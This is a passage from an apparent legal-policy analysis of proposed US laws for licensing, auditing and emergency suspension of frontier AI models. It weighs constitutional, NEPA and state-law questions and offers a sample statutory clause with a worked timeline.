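| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment | The developer's size | The assessor reports and the developer decides | A report at least every six months | No court approves a release | Introduced July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | 45 days at most, then renewable 90-day orders | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order | Introduced July 2026 |
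| Risk Evaluation Act | Testing duty from the start of training; release barred without it | The Energy Department tests but doesn't approve | None for the tests | No special provision | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident | Homeland security secretary | 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, five days for an answer | D.C. Circuit, if the company files within 60 days | Introduced July 2026 |
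| OpenAI's blueprint | Planned public release | CAISI evaluates and the developer decides | Congress would set one | None proposed | Company proposal |

Congress has enacted none of these bills, and they will lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a new law would still have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

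### Commerce, speech and fair procedure

Congress would rely on its power to regulate interstate commerce. That power easily covers a model sold over the internet. It less obviously covers a model that a company trains in Texas and uses only for its own research, but the Supreme Court has let Congress regulate local activity that substantially affects a national market. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), that activity included growing marijuana for personal medical use. A developer that spends billions on chips and uses the resulting model to build products would have a much harder time than those patients did arguing that its work is purely local.

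The First Amendment is a bigger risk. If releasing a model counts as speech, which the old encryption cases left unsettled, requiring a licence to release one would be a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and to bear the burden of proof. A licensing rule with no deadline for a decision would probably fail that test. A short waiting period that the government could extend only by persuading a judge would be much more likely to pass.

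Requiring public reports raises a separate First Amendment problem. Governments can usually make a business disclose plain facts about its products. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A law that makes developers publish test scores should be less open to challenge than one that makes them publish a judgement on whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. The FRONTIER Act comes close to requiring the latter.

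Due process generally allows the government to act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. Suppose the commerce secretary used the FRONTIER Act to suspend a model on 1 March, without warning. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days to rule on the request. The suspension could last until 15 April. No court could consider whether it was reasonable until the secretary issued a final order, and if the secretary let the suspension lapse instead, no court ever could. A shutdown like Anthropic's in June, which lasted 18 days, would end well before the suspension had to expire.

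The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. That exception does not clearly cover a claim that the secretary used the power to punish a company's speech, the kind of claim on which Anthropic won against the Pentagon in San Francisco. Courts would probably hear such a claim anyway, because they are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, but Congress could easily remove the doubt.

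Even so, the bill would give developers more protection than they have now. The Institute for Law & AI objects that officials currently use legally questionable powers without giving the company due process. Under the bill, the secretary would have to show the developer the evidence and prove that it supported the order.

### Whether a new licence would trigger NEPA

A licensing requirement could trigger NEPA review because it would create the federal decision that private AI development now lacks. A permit to train is the most likely to do so. Suppose the hypothetical developer trains on 100,000 H100 chips for 87 days, and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The run would use about 290 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 27,000 American homes use in a year. An agency could prevent that use by refusing the permit. The agency would argue, however, that the chips would otherwise be used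 for other work, which would also consume electricity.

No court has ruled on such a licence, but the argument is strong enough to cause delay. The 2023 amendments to NEPA allow an agency up to a year for an environmental assessment and two years for a full statement, far longer than the training run. The agency could try to create a categorical exclusion, but opponents might challenge it. The agency could rely on the exception that courts make for the EPA only if its own review weighed environmental harm.

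Congress should therefore expressly exempt any AI licence. It did this for the Clean Air Act in 1974 by providing that no action under that law counts as a major federal action. An exemption would remove a chance to study the electricity that training uses, but that study is more useful before anyone builds the data centre.

The FRONTIER Act has no such clause, but one is less necessary there because licensing an assessor has almost no physical effect and an emergency order would stop activity rather than permit it. The bill also requires large developers to file an annual disclosure statement, but that filing resembles the one in *Flint Ridge*, which did not trigger NEPA.

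### The state route

California's Environmental Quality Act of 1970 works much like NEPA, but it covers decisions by state and local bodies. The state's Supreme Court held in 1972 that the Act applies to private projects that need a public permit. A data centre on private land often needs discretionary approval from a city or county, so the Act can cover buildings that NEPA does not. It also requires agencies to adopt feasible measures to reduce significant harm. But the Act concerns the physical environment, and no Californian agency approves training runs or model releases.

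Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is more direct. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, whether or not they need anything from the state. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law with such a requirement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a core focus on published safety frameworks.

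A state that goes further may face a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits state interference with interstate trade. Lawfare argues that developers don't train a separate model for each state, so one state's rules on training could change the product for the whole country. The Supreme Court upheld a California law with national effects on pig farming in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), though Lawfare considers AI different. The argument would be stronger against a state requirement for a licence to train than against an audit, which leaves the model unchanged.

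Congress could also override state laws. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* that a technology central to national security and foreign relations is a matter for Congress. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own audit duties on developers, which would displace the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315. Developers would face an annual federal audit instead, and Illinois could no longer require a stricter one.

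### A sample clause

The following two sentences combine an assessment duty with a power to block:

> Anyone who trains an AI model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, must notify the Commerce Department 30 days before training starts. The developer must give the finished model to a licensed outside assessor, who must report on its dangers to the department within 30 days. The developer must not release the model or use it for anything except testing until 45 days after the assessor receives it. The department may extend that wait only by persuading a federal court that releasing or using the model would create a serious risk of killing more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing done under this section is a major Federal action under the National Environmental Policy Act.

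Suppose the invented developer gives up its federal contracts and takes no federal money. It still has to notify Commerce, because the training run triggers that duty. It trains for 87 days and hands the model to the assessor. The assessor reports by day 117, and the developer can release the model on day 132 unless a court has intervened.

If the new model would add about $5.5 million a day in sales, as before, the 45-day wait would delay about $247 million in sales, or 1.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The real figure would be lower, because the developer would have spent some of that time on its own tests anyway. The developer could not avoid the wait by serving only Americans, publishing the weights or keeping the model for its own research.

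If the assessor found a serious danger, Commerce would have at least 15 days to go to court. If Commerce did nothing, the developer could release the model however bad the report was. Requiring the assessor to publish a summary would make it harder to release the model quietly.

The full statute would need more detail:

- Commerce should be able to lower the computing threshold as well as raise it.
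- A developer that builds on an existing model should have to count the computing power used to train that model too, as in the FRONTIER Act.
- Minor updates should not restart the 45 days. OpenAI's blueprint suggests clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation.
- Fines should rise with revenue, so that breaking the rule never pays.

The clause would also do little about a foreign developer that publishes weights from abroad, since an American court would struggle to enforce it.

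### Delay, capture and political abuse

Critics worry that a review would slow useful products while rivals abroad carried on. A fixed deadline limits the delay, but an overloaded assessor might not finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that most of what OpenAI's scheme would need to work has yet to be built. If the FRONTIER Act passed in January 2027 and Commerce took the full 180 days to write the rules, developers might not have to hire an assessor until July 2028. Congress could introduce the notice and waiting period first and have CAISI do the tests until there were enough licensed assessors.

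Another objection is that the largest companies would write rules that suit themselves. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would bring accusations of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself.

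High thresholds partly address this, since a start-up that hasn't spent billions would avoid the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties. A greater risk is that assessors will be lenient with the companies that hire them. The bill requires assessors to show their independence and lets Commerce revoke their licences, but it also protects them from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. Commerce could instead assign an assessor to each developer and charge the developer for the work, so assessors would gain nothing by being lenient.

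The fear of political abuse has the best evidence, given how the Pentagon treated Anthropic. The Next Web notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch. Amodei wants any power to block models to come with protections against political favouritism.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a strong protection, but an administration could still try to avoid the procedure by giving another reason for the restriction, such as the risk that a foreign military would get the model.

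Requiring the government to go to court first offers better protection but takes time. The delay matters less under the sample clause, because the model is already on hold while the judge considers the evidence. Officials would need to act without a court order only when a model already in use suddenly proved dangerous. Congress could let them suspend such a model for a few days, long enough to get before a judge.
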